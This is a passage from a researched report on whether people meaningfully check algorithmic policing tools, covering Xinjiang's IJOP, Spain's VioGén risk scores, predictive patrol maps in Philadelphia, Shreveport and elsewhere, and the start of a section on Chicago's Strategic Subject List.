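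There is good evidence that the documents are real. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* says that the bulletins reached its journalists through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Several experts and intelligence sources confirmed their authenticity, and two people who had previously seen Zhu Hailun's signature recognised it. A person familiar with the IJOP app recognised the screens that Human Rights Watch had reconstructed from the app's code.

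The checks on the Aksu List were more extensive. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as close relatives. Human Rights Watch found 14 of 27 Chinese mobile numbers in the file on the messaging app WeChat, mostly with names, photos and locations that suggested the users were Uyghurs from Aksu. Coordinates embedded in recordings from the same source as the list led to a building that researchers had already identified as a camp. In the one check that failed, the researchers searched a court database for 20 people whose crimes the list records and found none of them, though the database is far from complete.

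Separate leaks also support each other. The Xinjiang Victims Database received a list of more than 18,000 prisoners and looked them up in the Ürümqi police files. About 93% of those with valid identity numbers appeared there as people of interest to the police, compared with an expected share of about 10% at most for randomly chosen men from Xinjiang's minorities. A forger would have needed access to the police's own data to produce this match.

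A genuine document can still contain false numbers. Prefectures had to report results to Zhu, so they had a strong incentive to exaggerate their activity. The bulletin's questionable arithmetic also raises doubts about how reliably it was compiled.

### Two accounts of the same job

People who worked in the system describe the checks in two very different ways. Those in Kang's investigation mostly describe obedience. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that IJOP's targets were "absolutely correct". Kang, who also drew on leaked documents and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers, reports that officials often obeyed the software's orders fearfully and without question.

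Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities put in charge of collecting information on her neighbours, watched a young official at a computer click a button labelled "Push Alert". The screen filled with names. The official explained that the authorities would detain and interrogate these people.

The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 described something closer to quiet evasion. Colleagues had once marked people as suspicious and seen the police take them away, but later they rarely marked anyone. If IJOP had lost track of a villager, they would go to his home and ask whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. When he said yes, they reported that everything was fine. They did the same with other kinds of mission, which were too numerous to do seriously. After years of this work, everyone wanted to leave. The official wasn't sure whether colleagues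 had changed out of conscience or tiredness.

Both accounts may well be true. Kang's witnesses mostly describe the height of the campaign in 2017 and 2018, but the paper clearances came later, when the arrests had slowed. The official also remembers the earlier period much as the witnesses do.

In both periods, officials could complete the form without finding out anything. At first they rubber-stamped IJOP's suspicions, and later they dismissed them just as automatically. An auditor who saw only the later forms would find a high override rate and might conclude that officials were challenging the software's flags, when they had stopped examining them. This was still much better for the villagers, since a careful official who followed the rules would have sent more of them to camps.

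The evidence for the paper clearances is thin because it comes from one anonymous official, and nobody knows how common the practice was. Abliz was an engineer, and officers may not have believed what they heard about the software.

### Trust, fear, quotas or indifference

If officials followed IJOP because they trusted it, they should have dismissed evidence that it was wrong. The case of Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, doesn't clearly show this. In February 2018, IJOP flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her that she was a good person and that it must be a mistake. Then he looked her up in IJOP, saw her name and changed his tone. According to Kang, he blurted out that this was serious and that she would end up in the camps. He seems to have been predicting what would happen to her, which he could do without changing his mind about her character.

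Others had plenty of reason to distrust the technology. A former police officer compared the cameras' results with people's identity cards and found that the cameras often misidentified them. Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly rated as high-risk. An official who invents a villager's answers must know that the form, and the flags that depend on such forms, can be wrong. Some officials probably believed in IJOP, but there is little direct evidence of it.

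There is much better evidence for fear. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, told Kang about a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps until the system flagged him too. Liu was too frightened to resist and went along with the arrest. The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China's abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* reports that Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand County, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. His superiors removed him and circulated reports of his supposed corruption to officials across the region. Anyone who read them would have understood the risk of openly overriding the system.

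Frightened officials could still falsify forms, as they did in the paper clearances, because they had most to fear from disobedience that their superiors could see. The app would show superiors an unfinished mission, but not a leading question asked at a farmhouse door.

Human Rights Watch's official said that once every area had an arrest quota, staff began to arrest people more or less at random, including drunkards, lazy people and people who argued in the street, and accused them of extremism. Neither trust nor fear of ignoring a flag can explain such arrests. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators also told Kang about arrest quotas. If officials needed a certain number of arrests, IJOP gave them a convenient supply of names, and they had little reason to check whether a name belonged on the list.

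Comparing each prefecture's quota with the number of people it detained would be a good test of whether quotas determined detentions. If they did, detentions should follow the quota even when the number of flags rises or falls. The June 2017 bulletin doesn't include any quotas. Different quotas could explain the large differences between Hotan and Kizilsu, but so could many other factors.

The last possibility is that the leadership didn't much care whether the people it detained were dangerous. In February 2017 Chen Quanguo, the region's party secretary, ordered officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Abliz said the authorities thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal go. This would explain why the man in Aksu whose check was inconclusive went to a camp, and why having a receipt for a phone did not help Inzhu's husband.

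Yet the authorities did care about some kinds of accuracy. They wanted the software bug fixed, and they wanted to know whether a phone's user was its registered owner. Police in Ürümqi scolded residents for sending in "filler" tips, such as a report of children urinating in a lift, because these wasted officers' time. The authorities wanted correct identities and correct facts about what people had done. But the policy already defined whether a phone call to a sister made someone a threat, and officials had no authority to reconsider that.

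This is the most convincing explanation of why so many harmless people ended up in the camps, while fear and quotas explain why officials carried out the policy. Political imprisonment in Xinjiang didn't depend on IJOP. Nearly everyone on the leaked list of more than 18,000 prisoners was sentenced between 2009 and 2015, before the police advertised the first contracts for the software. IJOP probably made it possible to find and process far more people, far more quickly.

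Xinjiang is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias than the phrase "computers cannot lie" suggests. Officers in Ürümqi met a man, recognised that he was harmless and recorded that they had no suspicion of him, but they still put his household under surveillance.

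## How often do Spanish police change the VioGén risk score?

Unlike officials in Xinjiang, who had no real authority to decide that a flag was wrong, Spanish police can disagree with VioGén. Each time the system scores a woman's risk of another attack, an officer has to say whether the score seems right. Campaigners, journalists and officials have repeated for years that officers agree with the score about 95% of the time.

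### From a questionnaire to police protection

Police use VioGén throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. In September 2026 they were following about 110,000 active cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). Each case pairs one woman with one man, so a woman with two violent former partners counts twice.

The officer interviews the woman, adds information from witnesses, documents and police databases, and marks each risk factor on a form as present or absent. The 2019 form has 35 factors, including weapons, death threats, jealousy and suicidal behaviour by the man. Each factor adds a set number of points, and the total determines the risk level. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the points mostly reflect how strongly each factor was associated with new violence in past cases. For an earlier form, experts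 also doubled the weight of most of the 13 factors they considered critical for homicide.

The risk level determines which protective measures police must take. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), an Interior Ministry book, lists the measures for each level. The cut-offs below come from the 2016 form, and the shares of cases are from 2021.

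| Level | Points | Share of active cases | Main police measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.4 | 45.3% | The same help as for anyone reporting a crime, plus advice on protecting herself |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% | A 24-hour phone number and occasional calls |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% | Occasional checks at her home and workplace |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% | Regular patrols and monitoring of the man's movements |
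| Extreme | Over 45.3 | 0.02% | Round-the-clock protection |

The designers set these cut-offs partly according to how many women the police had the resources to protect. A woman can therefore be rated "low" partly because other women seem to need the same patrols more. Police repeat the assessment after a new incident and otherwise at fixed intervals, from within 72 hours for extreme-risk cases to every 60 days for low-risk ones.

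Sources differ on whether officers can lower the risk level. Eticas says that they can only raise it. According to the ministry's book, officers who disagree with VioGén can assign whichever level they think most appropriate, as long as they give their reasons. The book describes the 2016 form and Eticas the 2019 one, so the rule may have changed. If officers can only raise the level, they can't correct VioGén when it overestimates the danger.

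### Where the 95% comes from

The figure of around 95% goes back to a doctoral thesis that Jorge Zurita Bayona completed in Madrid in 2014. According to the ministry's book, which cites the thesis, it measures how often officers agree with the automatic result. At the end of each assessment, the screen summarises the answers and the officer says whether he agrees. The book describes agreement as usually "very high". Zurita Bayona also contributed to the book, so the number that critics quote most often against VioGén comes from people close to the system.

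The 95% figure is a share of assessments, though some people have read it as a share of officers. Eticas, for example, writes at one point that "95% of police officers" chose not to alter the score. The two shares could differ, because a few sceptical officers could have made most of the changes while many others never made any.

The book also doesn't separate first assessments from follow-ups. Officers have little reason to dispute the result of a routine follow-up when nothing has happened, and such follow-ups made up 82.5% of all reassessments in one of the ministry's studies. If they make up most of the cases behind the 95% figure, the rate could be quite different when a woman first reports an attack.

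The figure is also old. The ministry replaced the form in 2016 and again in 2019, and a new version of the software, VioGén 2, followed in October 2024. The protocol written for it took effect in July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). Later reports don't seem to add a new measurement:

- AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) credits the 95% to a 2014 study.
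- The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* takes it from Eticas.
- The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, an investigation from 2024, attributes it to officials, who may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old number.
- Diss and Wilson (2025), in *Spain uses an algorithm to rank how safe women are*, repeat it after the new protocol took effect, but do not say that anyone measured it under that protocol.

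Even a new figure would not be directly comparable, because the 2025 protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level, according to the trade union confederation CCOO. Officers can therefore no longer raise a woman's risk level from negligible to low.

Even an override rate of 5% could make a big difference to protection. In 2015, only 5.8% of active cases were at medium risk or above, the levels at which police start checking on a woman's home. If officers used most of their overrides to move women into those levels, their judgement may have accounted for a large part of the protection that Spanish police provided. If they mostly raised women from negligible to low, the women got a few more phone calls. This comparison is rough, since the override rate is a share of assessments and the 5.8% is a share of active cases. The ministry's book does not report which levels officers changed, or in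 which direction.

The book also contains a hint that some officers adjust their answers instead of overriding the score. When the ministry's researchers tested the follow-up form on new cases, the spread of risk levels differed somewhat from what they had found when designing it. They attributed the difference largely to how officers used the system "according to their best judgement and experience". If officers were adjusting their answers, the true rate of disagreement is higher than 5%.

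Changes to the risk assessment form have probably moved more women between risk levels than officers changing scores have. The share of active cases rated as negligible risk fell from 68% in 2015 to just under 50% in 2017, after the ministry introduced the 2016 form, although the mix of cases may also have changed.

### What happened to women with low scores

The ministry told The New York Times that about 8% of the women whom VioGén scored as negligible risk, and 14% of those it scored as low risk, had reported being harmed again. The newspaper doesn't say how many women these percentages are based on or how long they were followed. At the time, Spain had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them in these two groups. If the same rates applied to those cases, between about 6,000 and 11,000 women would report further harm.

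Not all of these women were scored wrongly. A low score means an attack is less likely, so some women with low scores will be attacked even if the scores are as accurate as possible. The rate is at least higher for the higher score. But 8% is about one woman in twelve, which few people would call negligible. The Spanish term, *no apreciado*, is closer to "none detected" than to "negligible".

A better test is whether women who are attacked again tend to have higher scores than those who aren't. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study in which Juan José López Ossorio, one of VioGén's designers, and his team measured this using the area under the curve. This is the chance that, if you pick one woman from each group at random, the woman who was attacked again had the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect system would get 1. VioGén got between 0.658 and 0.8, which makes it clearly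 useful but still leaves many mistakes for officers to catch.

The New York Times found VioGén risk scores for 98 murdered women in reports by a Spanish judicial agency, and 55 of them (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. Working out how often VioGén is wrong would also require knowing how many women with the same scores survived, so the 56% is not its error rate.

In a group of 100,000 women who fit the national figures, about 83,000 would have one of the two lowest scores. According to the ministry, about 0.03% of women who report violence are later killed, which would be 30 women in this group. If 56% of the victims had low scores, as in the review, there would be 17 deaths among the 83,000 women with low scores, or about one in 5,000. The other 13 deaths would be among the remaining 17,000 women, or about one in 1,300. So most victims can have low scores even when women with higher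 scores face almost four times the risk of being killed. The inputs come from different years, and the review's 98 cases weren't a random sample, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Police protection also skews the mix of scores among the women killed. If patrols save some women with high scores, a larger share of those who die will have low ones. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It declined to give the newspaper the scores of all 247 women killed by partners or former partners since 2007 after a VioGén assessment.

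The homicide cases also provide little evidence about supervision, because they exclude women whom VioGén scored too low but who survived. Some of these women may have survived because an officer raised the score.

### When the judge relies on the score too

Officers send the score to prosecutors and judges, who can also order protection for the victim. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old who lived near Seville, told police that her husband had punched and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess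 her risk properly and protect her.

The judge may not have provided an independent check on the score, because VioGén's 2016 form includes the man's criminal record. The judge may have been reassured by that record twice, once directly and once through the score.

*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) describes a judge who disagreed with a low risk score in the Basque Country, where police use a different questionnaire, the EPV. The EPV rated a woman as low-risk, but the judge read the police report and thought the danger was high because her former husband was walking around the house and ringing the entryphone. The EPV did not take this stalking into account. Valdivia and colleagues also found that the EPV rated about half of severe cases as low-risk, and that judges had no clear guidelines on how to use its results.

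### The audit and the ministry's reply

Eticas, which audits algorithms, began offering the ministry a free internal audit of VioGén in 2018. The ministry held several meetings but never accepted the offer. In 2021 Eticas started an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. They interviewed women and lawyers and analysed public data on 1,000 women murdered by partners or former partners.

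Eticas and the ministry draw opposite conclusions from the 95% figure. Eticas says that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system. Its founder, Gemma Galdon, told Diss and Wilson that police who are "just pressing enter" aren't providing meaningful human intervention. The ministry's book says that the assessment doesn't rest on "a mere machine", because officers know the cases best and can correct the result. López Ossorio acknowledged to Diss and Wilson that officers experienced with VioGén tend to trust it, but argued that it reduces bias in their judgements. The 95% figure can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show whether officers changed the scores that were wrong.

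The audit has stronger evidence about the answers that go into the form. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of the audit, reports that over 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the questionnaire and only 35% had learned their score. A woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer that it's too low. Women who contact a survivors' group may have had worse experiences than most, but the problems they describe are plausible because many were in shock when they had to answer.

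An officer reviewing a VioGén score may have little information beyond his own incomplete notes, which the score mostly summarises. Lobna Hemid, for example, reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022. A police report seen by The New York Times noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the newspaper that police never interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

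Some of Eticas's other claims go too far. The summary says that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the system "can afford", so budget cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. Resources did influence the cut-offs, but that doesn't mean every budget change alters them. Galdon also told Diss and Wilson that none of VioGén's engineers ever had data on what happened to women after they were scored. But the audit describes a study that followed 3,907 women to check for new violence, and the ministry's book reports a later test on 7,147 new cases.

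The evidence that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women is weaker than the ministry suggests when it calls this an "incontestable fact". Government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the score, because Spain introduced VioGén almost everywhere at once, along with other measures. Most studies of VioGén's accuracy come from people who helped to build it or who work for the ministry. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville who has studied several such tools, told The Markup that "we don't really know" whether giving them to police improves the response to domestic violence.

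The debate has since shifted to the formula. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk. The share was also low in earlier years, at 0.2% in 2015 and 0.85% in 2021. After studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, the ministry is now preparing another protocol with additional risk factors, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

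Eticas proposed that officers add a written justification to every score. According to the ministry's book, officers currently have to give reasons only when they disagree with the score, and otherwise just confirm it.

### What officers achieve without a score

Police in England and Wales assess the same danger without a computed score. An officer asks the 27 questions on the DASH form, then uses the answers and professional judgement to grade the risk as standard, medium or high. If the grade is high, several agencies meet to plan help for the victim, which can include rehousing and support with restraining orders.

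Police forces grade domestic abuse cases very inconsistently. In 2014 some forces graded fewer than 10% of their cases as high-risk and others 80%, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Differences between the areas can hardly explain this gap. VioGén, by contrast, applies the same weights everywhere, so the same answers always give the same score.

The grades are also poor at predicting further violence. The institute summarises a study by Jeffrey Grogger and colleagues, who found them barely more accurate than a simple method that didn't use DASH. A machine-learning model that used two years of criminal history did better, and adding the DASH answers improved it very little. This fits what Turner and colleagues found.

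Successful protection probably isn't what makes the grades look so inaccurate, although it can make an accurate grade look wrong, as an arrest can. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) compared women graded high-risk in Greater Manchester with other women whose cases looked similar. It found no sign that the grade and the help that followed reduced repeat violence. Pressing charges against the man did reduce it, by about five percentage points, or almost 40%. The comparison could still miss differences that the police did not record.

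A stronger objection is that English officers grade the danger of serious harm, while Grogger and colleagues counted any new violence that police learned of. Officers could therefore be better at spotting the few women in mortal danger than these results suggest.

The DASH evidence suggests that Spanish police wouldn't necessarily protect more women by overriding VioGén more often. It doesn't show how well they would do with a score in front of them, because English officers grade the risk without first seeing one. But an officer who reweighs the same answers will probably do no better than the formula. He has a better chance if he knows something the form leaves out, as the Basque judge did about the man at the entryphone.

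## Do patrol officers go where the crime map sends them?

Patrol officers who disagree with a crime map can drive somewhere else without recording their disagreement on screen, as Spanish officers using VioGén must. In most of the forces that researchers have studied, nobody would have known. Researchers have therefore relied on riding along in patrol cars, officers' own accounts, time sheets and changes in crime to learn what officers do with these maps.

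### How past crimes become a few squares

HunchLab, a program that Philadelphia police tried out in 2015 and 2016, divided the city into squares 500 feet on a side, slightly bigger than a city block. According to *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), the program used crime counts for each square over periods of 28 to 364 days, and separate counts for the last three, seven and 14 days to catch repeat crimes. It could also use the density of bus stops, the distance to the nearest school, local rents and incomes, the day of the week and the police shift. A first decision tree predicted whether a crime would happen in each square, a second corrected the first one's mistakes, and the program repeated this correction several hundred times. It then converted the results into an expected number of crimes for each square and mapped the squares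 with the highest numbers.

PredPol needs only the type, time and place of past crimes. As Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, explains, it gives each square a constant background rate and adds something for every crime there in roughly the past year:

expected crime rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × time since each crime)

Here μ is the background rate, θ is how much each crime adds in total, and ω is how quickly that addition fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, the effect of a car theft would halve about every week.

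The police decide how many squares the model shows. The force that Jabri studied used 24 per district per shift. In the Philadelphia trial, HunchLab had to pick exactly three in every district, however quiet. Yet on about 40% of days in the first phase, the typical comparison district had no property crime during the shift, so there was no such crime to predict. The trial's version of HunchLab also added a little randomness, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring. Some squares were therefore not the ones with the highest predicted risk, and the map didn't show which.

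### How often the cars went

Satellite trackers in patrol cars can show whether officers visit the squares, but Philadelphia's police cars didn't have them at the time. German and Swiss forces couldn't use them, because police unions regard tracking as spying on staff and data-protection law restricts it. Even perfect tracking would overstate the map's influence, since an officer may drive through a square because it is on his way or because he would have gone there anyway. It is fairer to compare the squares on the map with squares that the program picked but the force withheld from officers. If cars spend 20 minutes per shift in the squares on the map and 15 minutes in the withheld ones, the map accounts for about five minutes.

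None of the researchers who studied these forces had the data to do this. In Philadelphia, they sat in the cars instead. The trial covered 20 police districts in two phases of about three months each. The first, from June to August 2015, dealt with property crime between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The second, from November 2015 to January 2016, dealt with violent crime between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m. In each phase the researchers randomly divided the districts into four groups of five:

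- Control districts carried on as usual, without the map.
- In "awareness" districts, officers heard about the squares at roll-call and were free to go there when their other duties allowed.
- "Marked car" districts did the same, and also set aside a marked patrol car for the squares.
- "Unmarked car" districts set aside an unmarked car instead, often with officers in plain clothes.

Crews in the dedicated cars had instructions to stay in the three squares as much as possible and to answer calls there. They could choose the order and length of their visits and could leave to back up a colleague who asked for help.

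Researchers joined 101 of these crews' shifts and noted what each car was mainly doing in every 15-minute period. Coverage of the target squares reached at least 50% for only 3.5 hours of the eight-hour shift in the property phase and 3.75 hours in the violent phase. For more than half of the shift, then, most of the observed crews seem to have been doing something else, even though patrolling the squares was practically their only job and a researcher was in the car. Some of this was unavoidable, since crews made arrests, took breaks and had to leave the squares to get around one-way streets.

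The researchers did not ride with officers in the awareness districts, the arrangement closest to ordinary use, so nobody knows how often those officers visited the squares. German and Swiss patrols, for example, usually had to fit risk areas in between calls. In one of the 62 interviews behind *Criminal Futures*, a senior officer said that some colleagues promised to take care of a PRECOBS alert, then put the handout in a back pocket and forgot about it. Nearly all the patrol officers said that they tried to visit the risk areas when they could, though one added that, in case of doubt, PRECOBS had a lower priority. The senior officer's account and the patrol officers' can both be true if patrols rarely had time.

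Paying for overtime did not guarantee patrols either. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police built their own model, which marked blocks orange or red if property crime seemed likely there in the coming month. From June to December 2012, three districts used these maps to direct extra patrols, while three similar districts sent extra patrols to places where crimes had already clustered. RAND evaluated the trial through interviews, focus groups, ride-alongs and police data. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on a common strategy, but these meetings never took place, and the two commands involved ran very different programmes.

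| | Command 1 (two districts) | Command 2 (one district) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Two officers per car | One officer per car |
| Routine calls | Did not answer them | Answered them between visits |
| Main targets | People with serious records, suspicious behaviour, minor offences thought to precede property crime | Truancy, drugs, people with warrants |
| Supervision | A dedicated sergeant, one supervisor to five officers | A shared supervisor, one to twelve |
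| Officer hours per district | 2,031 | 1,172 |

The hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60% between the start and end of the trial as funding and available staff declined, and opinions of the map had little to do with the drop.

British officers were more openly dismissive. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector imagined an app that would direct officers to a hotspot, much as Uber directs its drivers, and tell them, for instance, to patrol it on foot for 20 minutes. He expected officers to resist, so he proposed awarding them points for arriving and for finishing tasks. Some officers said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, and others said they would turn it off.

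Sandhu and Fussey don't say how many officers felt this way, and they found their interviewees through senior contacts and referrals rather than at random. They also report what officers told them rather than where the officers drove. But the answers show that usage figures can be misleading, because an officer who opened the app and ignored it would still count as a user if the force counted log-ins.

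### What officers had against the squares

The researchers in Philadelphia also wrote down what officers and supervisors told them in informal conversations during the shifts. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher sorted the notes from all 101 ride-alongs by theme in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*.

Many officers thought the squares were in the wrong places. Two officers on an evening shift thought two squares near main roads and shops made sense, but not a third in a quiet corner of the district. They said that roughly the same squares had appeared three nights in a row without any violence in them, and that the squares hadn't moved after a recent homicide a block outside one. The officers seem to have expected more shootings nearby, which was reasonable because retaliation sometimes follows a homicide.

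Other officers thought that trying to predict burglaries with a computer was hopeless. "There's a man petting a watering can," one pointed out to a researcher who supposedly believed it could work.

These criticisms are hard to assess. The researchers didn't check whether the squares had stayed in the same place for three nights, and some of the odd choices arose because the trial's rules required HunchLab to find three squares in every district. Nobody tested the officers' own predictions either. Several officers said the researchers should ask street officers where crime was, and a supervisor invited the research team to see "where crime really happens" on the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same crime data as HunchLab. Officers may have found those maps more acceptable because they showed past crimes and left officers to draw their own conclusions.

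British interviewees complained instead that the predictions were too obvious. The head of a digital policing unit said one tool had predicted shop thefts in shopping centres, and a detective inspector found that a domestic violence tool mostly flagged people and places she already expected to cause trouble. The complaints that surprising squares were wrong came from Philadelphia, and no study shows the same officers making both complaints. If officers do dismiss familiar predictions as useless and surprising ones as wrong, a map is unlikely to change their minds.

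British officers also objected that the data were biased. One said that police disproportionately stop and search young Black men, so a model trained on those searches would lead them to target young Black men. This is a good reason to distrust a prediction. Many officers wanted more discretion for themselves as the remedy, which is less convincing because, by this account, officers' own decisions had biased the data. An officer could correct for the bias only by doubting his own view of the area as well as the software's predictions.

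Much of the resentment in Philadelphia was about workload rather than accuracy. The officers in the dedicated cars came from the local district station, so every hour they spent in a square left colleagues with more calls to answer. One officer with ten jobs waiting asked sarcastically whether he was really going to patrol the grid. Another crew swore at the project each time they missed a call. That crew may have misunderstood the rules, because many officers didn't realise at first that they could leave their square to back up a colleague.

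German and Swiss officers had a similar problem, because prevention gave them nothing to show a supervisor. One described spending three hours in a residential area where nothing happened, while colleagues on a main road caught three drunk drivers and confiscated their licences.

Other officers went to the squares and decided for themselves what to do there. In Philadelphia they talked to residents, told a woman to stop begging outside a shop and sent some children home because of a curfew. One officer was pleased that the map took her down streets she had never patrolled in her years in the district. In Shreveport's Command 2, officers looked for truants and drug dealers in blocks that the model had flagged for property crime.

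This freedom can lead officers to treat a warning about a place as a reason to suspect certain people. Some German and Swiss officers said that in burglary risk areas they would look more closely at cars with Eastern European number plates. They had no instruction from PRECOBS to do this, although officers also said that they did it everywhere. Someone who reviewed only the choice of areas would miss the officer's decision about which cars to check, which matters most to the driver.

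### What happened to crime

If officers ignored the map completely, it should have made no difference to crime in the squares. Ratcliffe and colleagues compared the number of crimes in and around the squares with the number in control districts, where HunchLab also picked squares but the police never saw them.

| Patrol response | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 11% higher | 56% higher |
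| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the plausible range runs from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. Crime was too rare for a firmer answer. During the trial's shifts, the five control districts had only 68 property crimes in and around their squares in the first phase and 24 violent crimes in the second.

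The 31% fall could still be real. A marked car that keeps circling the same few blocks is easy to notice, and property crime also seemed to fall in the eight hours after the car had left. But this response kept a car from other work for a whole shift. Telling officers about the squares and letting them decide what to do had no detectable benefit.

In Shreveport, RAND found no evidence that crime fell more in the three districts with predictive maps than in the three without them. During the first four months, when officers put in the most hours, property crime in Command 1's districts was 35% lower than in the comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. The difference did not last once officers put in fewer hours. Command 1 had more officers per car, closer supervision and a clearer strategy than Command 2, so the map may have had little to do with its early success.

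Jabri's study is the best evidence that a map can have an effect even when no patrol car is set aside for it. In the unnamed American jurisdiction it covers, which has more than a million people, officers were supposed to visit PredPol's boxes between calls. In November 2019 the police added home and business burglaries to the crimes PredPol used, which changed some of the boxes on the map. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw with boxes chosen in the same way that they didn't see, which is similar to a randomised trial. The comparison accounted for earlier crime in each box and any overlap with the new map.

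When officers could see a box, serious property and violent crime in it was about 30% lower, with no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding blocks. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%, so this result doesn't really conflict with the lack of a detectable benefit in Philadelphia's awareness districts.

Jabri had no data on where patrols went, and inferred their presence partly from a rise in reports of gunfire. People may report gunfire more readily when police are nearby. The rise could also reflect more actual gunfire, but that would be odd while serious crime was falling. The most natural explanation is that some officers went to the boxes, though the study can't show how many or how often.

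In the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people for those crimes did not clearly fall. Black people were also disproportionately likely to be arrested in traffic incidents there. PredPol says it doesn't use race in its predictions, and officers have a lot of discretion over traffic stops, so what officers did after they arrived may explain part of the difference.

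### Is ignoring the map a kind of supervision?

The sceptical officers showed little automation bias, but their scepticism doesn't prove that humans remain in charge. Supervision means telling good outputs from bad ones, and an officer who ignores every square does this no better than one who obeys every square. In signal detection theory, both have zero sensitivity, because they respond to right and wrong squares in the same way.

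An officer who ignores every prediction can seem to have better judgment than he does, because violent crime in the predicted squares is rare. In Philadelphia's control districts, 24 violent crimes occurred in and around the squares over 460 district shifts, so an officer who predicted every evening that nothing would happen there would have been right at least 436 times. HunchLab's predictions were still of some use, because its squares and the blocks around them covered about 5% of the area but contained about 14% of the violent crime.

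Officers in Shreveport would have had the same difficulty. A red, or high-risk, block there was supposed to have at least a 60% chance of a property crime within a month. When the police tested the model on the second half of 2011, crimes happened in only about 25% of these blocks. Officers who doubted the red blocks therefore had some reason to, but 25% may still have been well above the risk on an ordinary block, and they could not have worked that out from a few quiet shifts.

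In many cases, officers skipped squares without judging the predictions. An officer who skips a square to answer a call about a man with a gun is probably making the right decision, but he would do the same if the prediction were excellent. If the prediction was good, residents lose whatever protection a patrol would have given them, and if not, it may reappear the next day because nobody has told the analysts. The complaint about the homicide one block away is on record only because a researcher was in the car.

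The clearest examples of supervision took place before the patrol cars left the station. The Swiss officer who dismissed a PRECOBS alert had looked at the burglary that triggered it. In Shreveport's Command 1, a lieutenant and crime analysts decided which of the coloured blocks to patrol after looking at recent crimes, suspicious activity, police interviews and earlier visits. They had the authority to leave blocks out, and they had information beyond the model's score. RAND doesn't report whether the blocks they chose had more crime than the ones they left out, so their judgement is also untested.

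A force could test whether patrol officers' local knowledge improves on the map. Officers would mark the squares they thought were wrong before each shift. The force would then withhold the whole map from patrols on randomly chosen days, so that extra visits couldn't affect the result, and compare crime counts in the rejected and accepted squares. If the rejected squares had clearly less crime, the officers would be catching errors. The test would need many squares and a long time, because even property crime came to only about one incident per district per week in and around Philadelphia's squares.

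## What happens when the system names a person or a car?

A square on a crime map may be gone by the next shift, and an officer who thinks it is in the wrong place can drive somewhere else. A flag on a named person lasts longer and still applies when they go to work or enter another district, and any officer who looks them up may see it. Officers can also act on the flag immediately by stopping and questioning the person.

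Listing the wrong man therefore does more harm than marking the wrong street on a map, which wastes 20 minutes of a patrol's time. Officers may stop him repeatedly, and the record of those stops can make him look more suspicious to the next officer.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 police in Chicago piloted the Strategic Subject List, a list of people at risk of shootings. A model picked 426 people, and local commanders received their names so that police could step in before anyone got shot. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, interviewed police leaders and observed the meetings where commanders discussed crime figures.

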